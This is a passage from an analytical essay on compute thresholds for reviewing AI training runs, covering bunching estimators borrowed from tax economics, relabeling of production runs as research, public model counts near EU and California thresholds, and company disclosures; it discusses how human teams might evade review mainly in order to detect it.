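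Reviewers need to understand the work. Koocher proposed to ask seriously ill teenagers, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. A physician on the review board objected, and other members began to doubt the study too. The board approved it after Koocher pointed out that researchers had used the same questionnaire for years without ill effects. A laboratory could have experienced researchers serve as reviewers for six months at a time, so that the people judging an ablation have run ablations themselves. It could also settle disagreements by vote, as Koocher recommends, because requiring consensus lets one outspoken member block a project. Keith-Spiegel suggests that reviewers write out their reasons for each refusal, partly because bias is easier to notice on paper, and give the researcher a chance to reply.

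### Late disclosure without punishment

Some teams will discover too late that they should have applied for review. A run may continue longer than planned, or an engineer may learn that a checkpoint came from a larger model than they had inferred from the log. Under a no-fault rule, a team that reports such a mistake promptly gets a review but is not punished.

Suppose review takes two weeks and the penalty for concealing a run delays the team by another ten. If the laboratory discovers one in five unreported runs, a team that stays silent loses an average of 2.4 weeks, which is 20% of 12. If the laboratory punishes late reports as severely as concealment, a team that comes forward loses all 12 weeks, so a self-interested team keeps quiet. A no-fault rule waives the penalty for teams that come forward, so they lose only the two weeks of review and do slightly better by reporting. But if the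 laboratory discovers fewer than one in six unreported runs, staying silent is the better choice even under the no-fault rule.

A team could also abuse the rule by launching a run first and disclosing it later, much as the investigator with the homework assignments did. It would wait the same two weeks as a team that applied in advance, but it would already have its model. To prevent this, the laboratory should protect only honest mistakes and runs that grew beyond their original plan, and it should deny protection to any team that gave false information about its plans. It should also lock the checkpoint until the review ends, so that nobody can deploy the model or continue training it.

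### When managers want speed too

One objection is that courteous reviewers do not change what a team gains by finishing first. Raymond De Vries, a professor at the University of Michigan, says in United Press International's *Scientific misbehavior may be commonplace* (2006) that competition in research leads to much more misbehavior than the news reports suggest. AI companies compete at least as hard, and a manager whose bonus or reputation depends on a release has little reason to ask why a large run is labeled an "ablation". Koocher heard of similar pressure on the heads of large university laboratories, who might have to lay people off if their funding ended.

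Neptune's experience supports the objection. Bootlegging was beneficial in the most successful units, and Criscuolo and colleagues argue that managers there have room to tolerate it and spare resources to support it. If AI companies work the same way, the teams with the best records will get the most freedom from review, and those teams are likely to run some of the largest experiments. Friendly reviewers may also become lenient. Koocher describes boards that want more research at their institution and let some studies pass with little scrutiny because they know everyone there.

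Supporters of trust can reply that a laboratory can trust its teams and still check their work. It can make review quick and helpful, then audit a sample of job records to see whether teams described their work accurately. The auditors should report to someone who does not depend on the release schedule. Checks can also strengthen trust, because honest teams lose out if others get chips sooner by mislabeling their runs. In *Normative dissonance in science*, a survey of 3,247 US scientists with federal health funding, respondents on average thought other scientists broke the norms of science more than they followed them. People who think this of their colleagues may want proof that the rules apply to everyone.

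This reply is persuasive for ordinary teams but weaker when senior executives want to avoid review, since they can overrule the reviewers and choose the auditors. An internal procedure can't solve that problem without help from the board of directors, an outside auditor or a regulator.

A laboratory could test whether better review works by randomly assigning half its teams to series approval and a five-day turnaround for six months while the others keep the old procedure. It could then audit the same share of runs in both groups. The most useful comparison would be the rate of false labels and undeclared stages found in the audits. The number of late disclosures would be harder to interpret, because it could rise if teams made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

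## Does a cluster just below a threshold show evasion?

If a log has far more runs just below the limit than expected, this suggests that the limit changes how large teams make their runs, or how large they say the runs are. It doesn't by itself show that teams are evading review. Even the weaker conclusion requires enough runs and a good estimate of what the log would look like without the limit. Economists who found such clusters had to consult other records to learn whether people had done less or had only reported less. A laboratory's managers will probably look at the log of past runs before they pay for audits or redesign its review, and they may take a cluster there as proof of evasion.

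### How economists measure a cluster

An auditor could study training runs with the method that Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) used for Spanish firms in *Under the Radar*. The auditor sorts the runs by size into narrow ranges, called bins, and counts the runs in each. The auditor then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to these counts, leaving out the bins near the limit, where teams may have changed their behavior. The height of the curve at each omitted bin gives the number of runs to expect there if there were no limit.

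The table applies this to an invented log from a much larger laboratory than the one in the earlier examples. The limit is still 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Runs expected from the curve | Runs in the log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 5.0 × 10^23 | 125 | 127 | +2 |
| 5.0 to 7.1 × 10^23 | 112 | 110 | −2 |
| 7.1 × 10^23 to 10^24 | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^24 | 90 | 52 | −38 |
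| 1.4 to 2.0 × 10^24 | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| 2.0 to 2.8 × 10^24 | 72 | 73 | +1 |

The log has 50 more runs than expected just below the limit and 50 fewer than expected above it. Economists call these the excess mass and the missing mass.

The result depends on which bins the auditor excludes. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez start the excluded range at the size where the number of firms stops falling and starts to rise. They then move the upper end of the range in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass is within 10% of the excess. They repeat this procedure on 200 resampled versions of the data to see how much the result could vary by chance.

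Equating the excess mass below the threshold with the missing mass above it makes sense only if every firm missing from above has moved to just below, and training runs may not behave that way. A team that abandons its plan leaves a gap above the threshold and adds nothing below. A team that splits a run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP into three removes one run from above the threshold and adds three of 7 × 10^23, which are too small to fall in the bin next to it. Relabeling a run doesn't change its size, so it causes no cluster. A cluster just below the threshold is therefore mainly a sign of trimmed runs or understated sizes. An auditor looking for split runs would do better to add up the compute in each lineage.

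The excess also gives a rough measure of how much teams cut their runs to stay below the limit. In the invented log, the excess is 50 runs, half the number expected in the bin just below the limit. If every team planning a slightly larger run had trimmed it, the extra runs would have come from the next half-bin, up to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But 52 of the 90 runs expected just above the limit are still there, so about 58% of teams in that range did not respond. Dividing the half-bin width by the 42% who did respond extends the range to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The log matches the expected curve again at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which serves as an upper bound.

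### Clusters among taxpayers and firms

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, searched US tax returns for clusters at incomes where the tax rate changes. He found a clear one at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The credit grows with earnings up to that kink, so reporting exactly that income brings the largest refund. Only the self-employed bunched there. Employers report wages to the tax authority, so employees have little room to misstate them, but a self-employed person may be the only one with a record of what they earned.

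Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for this pattern. This doesn't prove evasion, because self-employed people can also choose their hours more freely. Still, comparing self-reported figures with figures reported by someone else is a good design for a laboratory to copy. If some teams enter the size of their runs themselves and the computing cluster's software records it for others, bunching just below the threshold only in the first group would suggest false reporting.

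Saez found no bunching at the other kinks, apart from the income at which people begin to owe income tax. People may not have cared about those kinks, or may not have known where they were. Surveys of low-income families find that most have heard of the credit but far fewer understand how it works. Similarly, a log may have no cluster below the threshold only because few researchers have read the review rule.

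The nearest parallel to a review threshold comes from Spanish tax enforcement. In 1995 Spain's tax authority created a unit to monitor firms with annual operating revenue above 6 million euros. These firms faced closer scrutiny because the unit had more auditors per firm, but they paid the same taxes under the same procedures as smaller firms. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used the accounts that firms must file with the commercial registry from 1995 to 2007, which covered more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros.

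They found a significant cluster just below 6 million euros. Averaged over all firms that might have responded, reported revenue fell by 94,000 euros, or about 1.6%. Firms that did respond cut their reported revenue by between 276,000 and 520,000 euros. The lower figure implies that about two-thirds of firms with a reason to bunch did not, perhaps because hiding revenue may require keeping two sets of books or turning away customers who want to pay by card.

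Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used spending data to test whether the firms had really sold less or had only reported less revenue. A productive firm that deliberately sold less would need less material and labor per euro of revenue than an ordinary firm of the same size. If all the firms in the cluster had done this, materials and wages would each be a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. Wages were a smaller share below the threshold, but materials were a larger one. Firms that inflate their purchases and pay some wages off the books would produce this combination. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez do not make a causal claim, but they conclude that a real fall in output cannot be the whole explanation.

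Two other findings are reasons not to rely on clusters alone. Reported taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, and this difference continued well beyond the cluster. Some firms far below the threshold were therefore probably underreporting too, and looking for a cluster would not have identified them. Bunching was also stronger in industries that sell to other businesses and leave records of their sales, such as wholesaling and heavy manufacturing, than among shops and restaurants. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) report the same contrast in the published version of the study. Closer monitoring is a greater threat to firms when there are records to check, so those firms have more reason to avoid it. If a laboratory has no cluster, its teams may be honest, or they may not think its review is worth avoiding.

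In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used this drop to estimate that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. Their calculation treats firms with 49 employees as having chosen to stay small. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared firms' declared headcounts with records of the people they employed, and found that much of the cluster came from underreporting. A firm that declares 49 employees but has 55 hasn't given up any growth, so the same cluster could mean that the laws cause a large economic loss or that many firms misreport their size.

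A laboratory can compare a team's own figure with an independent record in the same way. At half of peak speed, a run of 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP on the chips in the earlier example takes about 545,000 chip-hours. If the cluster's meter shows 700,000, either the chips ran at 39% of peak speed or the team understated the run. Chips often run this slowly, so one such run is weak evidence of understatement. But if runs just below the limit regularly seem slower than both smaller and larger ones, the auditor has good reason to suspect that their logged sizes are too low.

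### Doubts about the curve

All these estimates depend on a curve drawn through a region where nobody knows what the numbers would have been without the threshold. Blomquist and colleagues, who published the final version of their critique in 2021, showed how much the choice of curve affects the estimate. In the earlier tax example, 2,500 extra taxpayers reported an income of $50,000. An economist who expected two taxpayers per dollar of income concluded that they had come from the next $1,250, which gave an elasticity of 0.2. Nobody can check the assumed density, because those taxpayers have moved. With the same data, a density of five per dollar would mean that they came from only the next $500 and would lower the estimated elasticity to 0.08, while a density of one per dollar would raise it to 0.4.

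Economists have responded by setting a plausible limit on how uneven the hidden part of the distribution could be and calculating the range of estimates that limit allows. For the Earned Income Tax Credit, the estimates for unmarried self-employed people are robust to these assumptions, while those for married self-employed people depend heavily on them. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by observing similar people under different tax schedules instead of inferring everything from one.

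A natural cluster of runs just below the limit can look like a response to the limit when there is none. This is a bigger problem for an auditor than some uncertainty about the size of an elasticity, which the auditor doesn't need. Suppose a laboratory books chips in three-week blocks of 1,000. A run that fills one block at half of peak speed takes 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^24. Engineers also like round numbers, and training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. All such runs would count as excess over a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the log, even if they were just as common before the laboratory had a limit.

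### Public models near the legal thresholds

Outsiders who look for a cluster below the legal thresholds have few models to count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including two above 10^26. That leaves about 28 between 10^25 and 10^26. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, at the same density just below the European threshold of 10^25, about four would fall between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

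Chance alone can double such a small number. If an analyst expects four models and each appears independently, there is about a 5% chance of finding eight or more. An analyst who checks three thresholds, each with four expected models, has about a 15% chance of finding at least one such cluster. Real models are not independent, because a developer may train several versions of similar size, which could fill most of the bin.

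Public lists also leave out many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. At least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP at the time, but only 156 were notable by that standard. Even among notable models, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 base models from 2023. If developers near a threshold are more reluctant to publish their compute, the cluster would be missing from the list that analysts use to look for it.

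Thresholds may also affect whether companies release a model at all. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that regulation could make models above a threshold less attractive to release. Analysts would see fewer models above the threshold and no extra ones below it. Even if regulation has no effect, a similar gap can occur when the threshold is close to the largest runs anyone can afford. Epoch AI reports that in a typical year only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Estimating bunching with a polynomial requires data on both sides of the threshold, and near the frontier there is almost none above it.

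The sample of models will grow. In 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though its more cautious scenario had about 10 by 2027. Even with 200 models, measurement error would remain a problem, because the only compute figure for many of them would be an outsider's estimate.

The figures that developers report also have a wide margin of error. The European Commission allows a 30% error, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have taken as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Any model reported above about 7.7 × 10^24 could actually be over the threshold. That range covers most of the bin where an analyst would look for bunching.

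The margin can even create a cluster without any change in the runs. Suppose a provider estimates 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP from parameters and tokens, but 9.6 × 10^24 from chips and time. Both figures are within the margin, and the provider reports the lower one. If many providers did the same, models would cluster just below the threshold even though every reported estimate was honest. The Commission could ask for both figures whenever either is within 30% of the threshold.

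### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, but this doesn't show that they were close to it. As backslashN notes, Kaplan adds that in many cases the models used "considerably less". A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would be far below the threshold. Without a figure for each model, nobody can say whether the models cluster just below it.

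McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media, saying it covered "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to IT之家, he thinks outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Like Kaplan, he credits efficiency gains from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

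Outsiders' estimates of training compute could be off by a factor of three. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. He also pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Errors this large could make a public list show a cluster that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

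Efficiency explains how Anthropic could build strong models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not why it didn't combine its better methods with more compute, which would presumably have made the models stronger still. The company may have had ordinary reasons to stop earlier, since chips are scarce, larger models cost more to run for customers, and a shorter training run allows an earlier release. A wish to stay below a legal threshold would lead to the same figures.

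Anthropic's support for a lower threshold counts against that last motive. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and he considers it reasonable that Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 may cover more Claude models. He also accepted that publishing the figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. A company that had sized its models to escape regulation would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower. However, supporting a proposal has almost no consequences for a company until a legislature adopts it.

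Anthropic also had little to gain by avoiding 10^26. A model just under that line would still exceed the European threshold, which is ten times lower and brings heavier duties. In California, one model above 10^26 makes the company a frontier developer, so if its largest models are above the line, keeping the others below it saves only the transparency report for each. Avoidance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but neither the disclosure nor McCandlish's account of it can rule out avoidance.

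### How many runs a laboratory needs

A laboratory's own log is a better place to look than a public list, because it can contain far more runs and record their sizes more accurately. In the table above, the auditor expected 100 runs in the bin just below the limit and found 150. If runs arrive independently, the count would usually vary by about 10, or one standard deviation, so 150 is five standard deviations too high. A count at least that high would occur by chance about twice in a million tries. Experiments come in batches, so chance clusters are more common than that, but hardly common enough to explain an excess of 50.

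Few laboratories will have that many large runs. A laboratory must make about 650 runs in each tenfold range of sizes to expect 100 in a bin of this width. The smaller laboratory in the earlier examples plans 50 runs a year, so it would expect only about eight in the same bin, and 13 or more would fall there by chance in roughly one year out of 20.

Each year, a two-week review gave ten teams a reason to trim their runs. If all ten did so, the count would rise to about 18, and an auditor would probably notice. If only three did, the expected count would be 11, and the auditor would have less than a one-in-three chance of seeing 13 or more. Several years of data would help if the limit and the kind of work stayed much the same. A lower limit would help more, because small experiments outnumber large ones.

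The test also needs a complete log. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would list the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the number of chip-hours. The database is meant to verify how much compute a company devotes to making its models more capable, but an auditor could also use it to count runs by size and compare the sizes with the hours used. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If the sizes of single runs were that accurate, a cluster within 10% of the limit would be visible. It would not be visible with the European Commission's 30%.

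Even a clear cluster does not show which teams avoided review. Of the 150 runs in the table, about 100 would have been there without the limit, so accusing a randomly chosen run's team of avoiding review would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The remaining runs would include some from teams that openly trained a smaller model, which is what the limit encouraged them to do. The excess justifies a closer look at the whole bin, and perhaps a change in the rule, but not a penalty against a particular team.

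### Evidence about motive

The best way to learn whether a limit causes a cluster is to see what happens when the limit changes. When Pakistan reformed its taxes, the clusters at the old notches disappeared. If the larger laboratory raised its limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, teams that had sized runs to avoid review should start sizing them just below the new limit. If the cluster stayed near 9 × 10^23, the cause would more likely be something like the three-week chip bookings. The auditor should leave out the months around the change, because teams may delay large runs until a looser limit takes effect or rush them through before a stricter one does.

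Public data allow only a weak version of this test. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. A model was likely to exceed 10^26 at about that time anyway, because the compute used for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the timing is only weak evidence that developers had been staying below the threshold to avoid reporting.

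The record for Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that the company told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and that later ones would be "much bigger" (quoted on Willison's blog, March 2025). California had not yet passed SB 53, so that law can't have influenced the model's size. But the federal threshold was probably still in force during much of its training, so the model is a poor baseline for what Anthropic would build without a threshold. Anthropic also told Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the later models may well have been much bigger and still have stayed under 10^26.

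An auditor can also run the same test at sizes where no duty begins. If runs cluster just below 5 × 10^23 as well as just below 10^24, the teams may just like round numbers. Another such size is the lower figure that the European Commission consulted on before it settled on 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. That figure never took effect, so a cluster below it today would need some explanation other than avoidance. Exempt runs inside a laboratory also provide a check. An ablation gets no review at any size, so if ablations bunch below the limit too, the wish to avoid review is probably not the reason.

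Planning documents can show what a particular team intended. Suppose a team books 1,000 chips for 49 days, prepares 5 trillion tokens of data and then stops after 23 days, at 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The booking shows that the plan changed, and messages from that week may show why. A message that reads "stop here so we can skip the review" would establish the motive but not evasion, because a team that accepts the weaker model has made a real reduction. If the team instead continues from the checkpoint a month later and records the work as an unrelated project, it has broken an aggregation rule and lied about it.

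Teams that expect auditors to read their messages will write them more carefully, so records kept for other reasons, such as chip bookings and data orders, are more reliable. A team that understated either one to look innocent would not get the chips or data it needs for the larger run.

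## Can exploratory work be told apart from production work?

Relabeling leaves no cluster in a log, so a reviewer has to judge the label itself. This is fairly easy once the company has decided what to do with the model, because good records show whether its weights went into a product. It is much harder before the run starts, when the label describes a plan that the team may change in good faith.

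### What the research exclusions leave out

Whether a model counts as research affects a company's duties under the EU's AI Act, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only to study it, and never puts it on the market, therefore has none of a provider's duties for that model.

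The research exclusion ends when a company first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. A research label therefore can't permanently exempt a released model, but it can delay the company's duties. A company that regards a run as an experiment would not send the European Commission the usual early notice that it expects to cross the threshold. If it later decided to release the model, the Commission would learn about the run only after training had ended.

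The Commission's guidelines also don't require developers to count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer throws away. Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, doesn't count either.

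The way a company describes its synthetic data generation can determine whether it exceeds the European threshold. The compute used to generate data counts even if the provider discards the data, unless it came from a failed experiment. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and keeps a tenth of them. Its main training run takes 3 × 10^24, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the company instead describes the work as ten separate experiments, nine of which failed, it counts only 8 × 10^23 for the data, and the total falls to 3.8 × 10^24. An investigator would have to find out whether the ten batches tested different methods.

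The word "humans" in the guidelines causes a newer difficulty. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If an AI agent runs 50 small experiments, reads the results and uses them to set up the large run, it isn't clear that any human has learned a lesson. Read literally, the guidelines might count those experiments, even though they would exclude identical ones whose results an engineer had read. The Commission wrote this passage in July 2025 and says the list may change as technology does.

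Regulators can sometimes look at who did the work instead of judging its purpose. When the Commission chose its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it dropped several smaller models from its reference examples because universities and research non-profits had trained them only for research. This doesn't help with a large AI company, where the same staff do research and build products on the same chips.

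### Whether discarded branches should count

Developers often train several versions of a model from a shared checkpoint and keep the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that the discarded versions be left out of the count, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The Forum treats training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, so counting operations that didn't contribute to the final weights would make the measure less accurate. Casper and colleagues want to count all the compute a project used, including the discarded versions, so that developers have fewer opportunities to game the threshold.

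The choice of counting method can decide whether a model needs review. Suppose a developer trains a checkpoint with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, continues it in four different ways at 2 × 10^24 each, and ships one of the results. The model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the Forum's method but 1.3 × 10^25 by Casper and colleagues' method, which puts it above the European threshold.

The Forum has a good point about comparability. Two developers could finish with identical models, one after a single attempt and the other after four, and counting every attempt would give the less efficient developer heavier duties. It would also discourage people from trying a second approach when the first looked doubtful. But picking the best of four branches improves the expected result, just as picking the best samples improves the data. The Commission counts discarded samples for that reason, so it would be odd to ignore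 discarded branches that served the same purpose.

A laboratory could settle most cases by asking whether the team would have shipped a branch if it had scored best. If so, the branch's compute counts, but not if the team trained it only to learn something, such as how the model behaves without one kind of data. This question is narrower than whether the work was "research", and a reviewer can look for evidence, such as whether the team gave all four branches the same final tests.

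### What Chinese firms called research

The best measurement of relabeling comes from tax economics. China cuts the corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15% for high-technology firms whose research and development spending reaches a minimum share of sales. Since 2008 that minimum has been 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu found that firms clustered just above these minimums.

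A firm can reach the 4% line by doing more research or by labeling other spending as research. Suppose a medium-sized firm sells goods worth 100 million yuan, makes a taxable profit of 10 million and spends 3 million on research. If it relabels 1 million yuan of office costs as research, it reaches the line and saves 1 million yuan in tax without changing anything it does.

Chen and colleagues could detect this because Chinese accounts list research as one part of administrative expenses. Firms' other administrative expenses, relative to sales, dropped abruptly just above the line. If firms had really done more research, these expenses should have been about the same on both sides. To estimate how much spending firms had relabeled, the economists built a model that also used the firms' later productivity, since real research should raise productivity and relabeled office costs should not.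 They estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled.

So most of the reported research was real, even with a large reward for stretching the term. AI laboratories face different rewards and auditors, so the figure doesn't carry over to them, but the method does. A laboratory that exempts ablations should check whether another category shrank when the exemption began. If large ablations rise from ten a year to twenty while large production runs fall from thirty to twenty, some teams have probably relabeled production runs as ablations.

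The laboratory can also check whether the work produced what its label implies. An ablation needs a comparison run without the change under study. If a 49-day "ablation" has no matching run in the log and the team has not written up what it learned, the laboratory has reason to question the label.

Chen and colleagues also found that when relabeling is common, a notch can be more effective than an ordinary tax credit. A credit on every yuan of research rewards every firm for relabeling, whereas a notch rewards it only in firms that can reach the threshold. Similarly, if a laboratory phases in review gradually but still exempts exploratory work, many more teams gain from calling their work exploratory, which complicates the case for a gradual phase-in.

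### Disputed labels outside AI

US air pollution law has a similar exemption. An old power plant can keep running without modern pollution controls until its owner makes a major modification that raises emissions, but "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" doesn't count as one. Utilities replaced large parts of old boilers and called the work routine. In November 1999 the federal government sued seven of them, saying they had in effect rebuilt plants to keep them running longer.

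In 2003 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against Ohio Edison over 11 projects at its Sammis plant, which had cost about $136 million. Ohio Edison had called the work routine maintenance, and the judge compared that label with the company's other records. Routine maintenance happens regularly and costs relatively little. A plant's own staff usually do it, and accountants book it as an expense. Ohio Edison had hired outside contractors and booked the work as capital investment. The company later agreed to spend about $1.1 billion on pollution controls.

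An auditor at an AI laboratory could make the same comparison. A team that logs a run as an ablation may have charged it to a product budget, bought data licensed for commercial use, or told sales staff when to expect a model.

But the utilities had some basis for their position. They argued that the whole industry did such work and that regulators had tolerated it for years. In the same month as the Ohio ruling, a federal judge in North Carolina agreed with Duke Energy that "routine" should mean routine in the industry rather than routine for one boiler. The word "ablation" is ambiguous in the same way, because a run can be an ordinary experiment by the standards of the field and still be the largest the laboratory has ever done.

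To settle disputes over what counted as routine, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in 2003 that would have treated replacing equipment as routine if the work cost no more than 20% of the unit's value. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute covered "any physical change". A laboratory writes its own rules, so it can set a similar cap, for example by not treating any run above twice its review limit as exploratory. Teams could still keep runs just under the cap, but it would limit the size of the runs they could falsely label as exploratory.

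People can honestly disagree about a label, as a dispute over a hospital project shows. From 2004, the physician Peter Pronovost and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University helped more than 100 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan, adopt a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Doctors had to wash their hands, clean the skin with chlorhexidine and take a few other simple precautions. Within 18 months, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

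The university's review board had classed the project as exempt. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided in 2007 that it was human-subjects research and should have been reviewed. Many doctors objected that the hospitals had only made sure staff followed accepted practice. Both descriptions were reasonable, because the project improved care and also collected data on whether the method worked. In February 2008 the office said that hospitals could keep using the checklist without review, and that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review and not needed each patient's consent.

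In medicine, calling a project "research" brought more oversight, so Pronovost's team had a reason to avoid the word. In an AI laboratory, the word usually brings less oversight. If a label can change how much review a project gets, people will argue for whichever label helps them. The office's final position suggests that a quick review for doubtful cases would make the label matter less. Such a review would have taken the hospitals little effort and might have prevented the dispute.

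### "Experimental" and "non-frontier" models

AI companies have already used labels of this kind to explain why a newly released model lacked safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The model went first to developers and paying subscribers, and within days to all Gemini app users. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published one in mid-April.

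OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the company's name for a model's safety report. A spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it introduced no new ways for users to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released.

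A similar question arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it did not think this model could. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had complied with the law.

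In each case the company chose the category, applied it openly and gave a reason, which is closer to lawful avoidance than to evasion. The "experimental" label is the least convincing, because Google offered the model to the general public. Under the EU's definition, such a release would probably have ended the research exclusion, though the duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025.

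All three disputes concern release, and they give no evidence of how any company labeled a training run. Google evidently built Gemini 2.5 Pro to be a product, and nobody has suggested that it logged the training as an experiment to escape review. The cases do show that a company can stretch a category that has no outside definition even when journalists and customers are watching, and fewer people would notice if it did so internally.

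The next disputes may be over how companies label their compute use. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would slow AI development by limiting how much compute companies use to make models more capable. Companies would then have a reason to call borderline work "safety research". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works if companies reframe what they do, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

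Anthropic was similarly cautious in reporting its own compute use. According to IT之家, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, went to safety research, excluding work that served both safety and other purposes. A company that wanted to look good could have counted that mixed work as safety research and reported a higher figure from the same logs.

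### Why machine learning blurs the line

In machine learning, an experiment and a product may use the same code, data and chips, so inspecting these may reveal less than inspecting a power plant's boilers. Developers also plan large runs from small ones. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Suppose a team wants to choose between two mixtures of training data for a run of 10^25 FLOP. It tries each on three smaller runs and measures the loss, where lower is better. These figures are invented:

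| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with mixture A | Loss with mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| 10^23 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 1.79 | 1.71 |

Mixture A is better in the two smallest runs. But its loss falls by 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, while the loss with mixture B falls by 10%, so the team expects B to be clearly better at full size. The six experiments take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about 2% of the large run. The team discards all six models but uses their results to choose the mixture for the product.

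Laboratories choose experiments with decisions about large training runs in mind. *Turning compute into intelligence*, from the investor newsletter Air Street Press, describes the view of Ted Moskovitz, a researcher at Anthropic. In his account, staff consider whether an experiment's answer will help make Claude smarter, and useful results go to the people who plan the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. Little of this work would count as "exploratory" if the term meant work with no connection to a product.

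Many influential experiments have also been far too small for any review threshold to matter. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original publication. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the ablations. The invented laboratory's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 25,000 times higher.

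Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways to carry out the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 even if no project had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

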